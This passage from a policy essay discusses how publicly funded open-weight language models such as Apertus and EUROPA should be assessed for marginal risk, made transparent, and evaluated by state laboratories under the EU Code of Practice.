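A popular alternative is to ask how much a release would add to existing risk, which researchers call its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing this. An analyst describes a threat, then asks how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend themselves against the increase, and states any assumptions. For fraudulent emails, the analyst would need to show how many more people would lose money, not just that a model can write such an email, because criminals could already write them and spam filters and banks already stop many.

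Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was not enough to establish the added risk of open models. It gave little support either to people who wanted strict controls or to those who thought the danger was negligible.

The method suits Apertus well. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the 70B model scored 0.4 percentage points below Llama 3.3 70B, so someone looking for that knowledge would have gained nothing by waiting for the Swiss model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a harder case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. But two open models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well, so the release added less risk than its score alone would suggest.

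This approach is weak because small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous one. Every builder could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, yet after fifteen releases the chance would have doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point but does not include this calculation.

Builders can avoid much of this problem by comparing their models with a baseline that does not improve every few months. For its weapons tests, the Apertus team asked how much the model added to a quick web search, which is a fairly stable baseline. For hacking and sexual abuse, it compared the model with other open models, so each more dangerous release makes the comparison more permissive.

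The Code of Practice uses its own version of the marginal risk test. A builder may skip outside evaluation before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests and have no known differences likely to add material risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The builder must also know enough about the reference model to have done that assessment itself, which favours fully open reference models like Olmo because outsiders can examine how Ai2 made them. The Code limits the gradual increase in risk but does not quite prevent it, because builders may disregard small improvements that add no material risk, and a model released under this allowance could perhaps become the reference for the next one.

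General comparisons can also miss public models' distinctive strength, which is often their command of smaller languages. Bilingual reviewers gave Apertus 1.5 8B 77.1 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. EuroLLM-22B scored 3.5, and a French company's model of similar size to Apertus scored zero. This ability serves Romansh speakers, but it also means that Apertus might help a fraudster write to them convincingly when many other models could not. Assessments of a public model's added risk should begin with what it does better than its competitors. For these builders, that will usually mean testing scams and propaganda in small languages before testing virology in English.

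Proportionate duties are still the most sensible rule for today's public models. They direct scarce experts to the releases that could do the most damage, and they let a university publish a useful model without meeting the same requirements as OpenAI. But the baseline should stay fixed, and builders should have to compare their models against it rather than assume the result.

### More openness from builders that spend public money

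Tan and colleagues, who support public AI, want publicly funded projects to offer public access and accountability in return. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that public institutions building them on documented data offer an alternative to dependence on a few companies. They also publish the charter that sets out their model's values and the method they used to train the model on it, so someone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model.

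Openness can also make a model safer by helping outsiders find faults. With version 1.5, the Apertus team launched Apertus Claritas, a public collection of studies on what happens inside its models. In one study, researchers tried to detect invented facts from a model's internal activity. The method had worked on Llama but at first failed on Apertus, because the numbers representing that activity grew about a hundredfold towards the later layers. Once the researchers corrected for this, the method could tell an invented statement from a correct one about 90% of the time when given one of each. The finding led the team to reconsider one of its training settings. The team also publishes versions of the model from earlier in training, so researchers can look for when a fault first appears.

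Özcan and colleagues object that publishing the data and code along with the weights also gives attackers more to work with. EleutherAI accepted this point when it withheld the documents that its filter had removed. The danger is small for most of what Apertus publishes, such as lists of web pages and translation data, but not for a collection of virology papers chosen because they might help with weapons.

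Releasing a model openly also does not make its builder accountable for the decision to release it. Anyone can inspect Apertus's weights, but not the criteria that would have stopped its release. A publicly funded builder could publish its thresholds, the evaluators' overall judgements and the name of the office that made the final decision, and give the sensitive material to a regulator. The Code requires companies to send the AI Office at least five random examples of questions and answers from each relevant test, so that officials can check the results themselves.

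This kind of accountability should accompany safety tests and cannot replace them. Outsiders might discover from the published data why a model was dangerous, but the model would still be on thousands of computers.

### If a public project trains at frontier scale

Europe is already paying for larger models. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge for models with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion weights, almost six times the size of the larger Apertus model. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

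*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, sets out the challenge's conditions. The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity and must publish the weights. A private company had to lead each bid, and universities could only be partners. EUROPA therefore uses public resources but is not a public builder in the sense that the Swiss universities are.

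Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The Swiss National AI Institute received roughly a fiftieth of that sum from the ETH Board, 20 million francs for four years.

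Size alone would not put these models at the frontier. EUROPA's model could have 400 billion weights and still trail the best open models from companies, and a comparison with existing open models might then justify its release. A public project that produced one of the most capable models in the world could no longer point to an equally capable model that people could already download, or rely on limited ability as its main safeguard. It would need outside evaluators for all four of the Code's risks, and until the release it would have to guard weights that foreign governments might want to steal.

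The contest's terms also create a conflict. The winner must comply with the AI Act and publish the weights, but if the model passes the Act's threshold, complying may require keeping them private. A consortium that has promised open weights in return for computing time has a strong incentive to find the risks acceptable. Funders should state from the start that a builder may keep its grant if tests justify withholding the model. They could also budget separately for safety work, so that builders aren't tempted to spend the money on a longer training run.

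A model can still be useful if its weights are withheld from the public. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting vetted researchers download risky models under security rules, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. They admit that this stops short of full openness and needs continuing investment. A public builder could also offer the full model to hospitals and schools through its own service, and publish a smaller version for everyone else. It would then have to pay for a permanent service and staff to watch for abuse, a considerable change for a university used to publishing a model and moving on to the next.

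### Whether state laboratories could supply the missing tests

Governments already employ many of the specialists that public builders lack. Özcan and colleagues propose pairing AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. The agencies would contribute classified knowledge, and the institutes would turn the results into guidance that others can use. The Apertus team in Switzerland tried a simple form of this by giving two federal laboratories early access to version 1.5 of its model.

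Open-weight models suit this arrangement. A laboratory can copy the weights onto its own secure machines, train the model further on restricted material and ask it classified questions without the builder seeing them. It can also test models that are already public without asking permission. One laboratory could reuse much of its equipment and many of its questions to examine the next versions of EuroLLM, Salamandra and Prelude. This would be far cheaper than each consortium hiring its own toxicologist.

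Under the Code, a company may reuse earlier assessments that still apply, so frequent updates, such as the twice-yearly ones planned for Apertus, need not overwhelm a public builder. An update that mainly removes personal data might need only a quick check that the model had not gained dangerous abilities. A new version trained from scratch would need the full set of tests.

Capacity is a more serious problem. Safety institutes have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues note that Britain's institute concentrated on frontier models, while Singapore's focused more on particular applications. The Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but a large state university may not qualify. The EU could extend the offer to any publicly funded builder, starting with those whose models do unexpectedly well on cheap tests.

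A laboratory's verdict also depends on the question it was asked. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies studied specialised tools for designing proteins and found that they could not design a pandemic pathogen on their own. The research organisation RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations agreed that an attacker would still need a lot of expertise, but one report sounded much more urgent than the other. A public builder should therefore publish which threats the laboratory examined as well as whether the model passed.

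State laboratories are also not fully independent when they test a model that their government has paid for and wants to succeed. A laboratory in another country could repeat the most important tests, perhaps through the international network of safety institutes. At a minimum, a public builder should let the state laboratory publish its own short conclusion without the builder's approval. Spiez Laboratory could do this for the next version of Apertus without revealing anything useful about chemical weapons.
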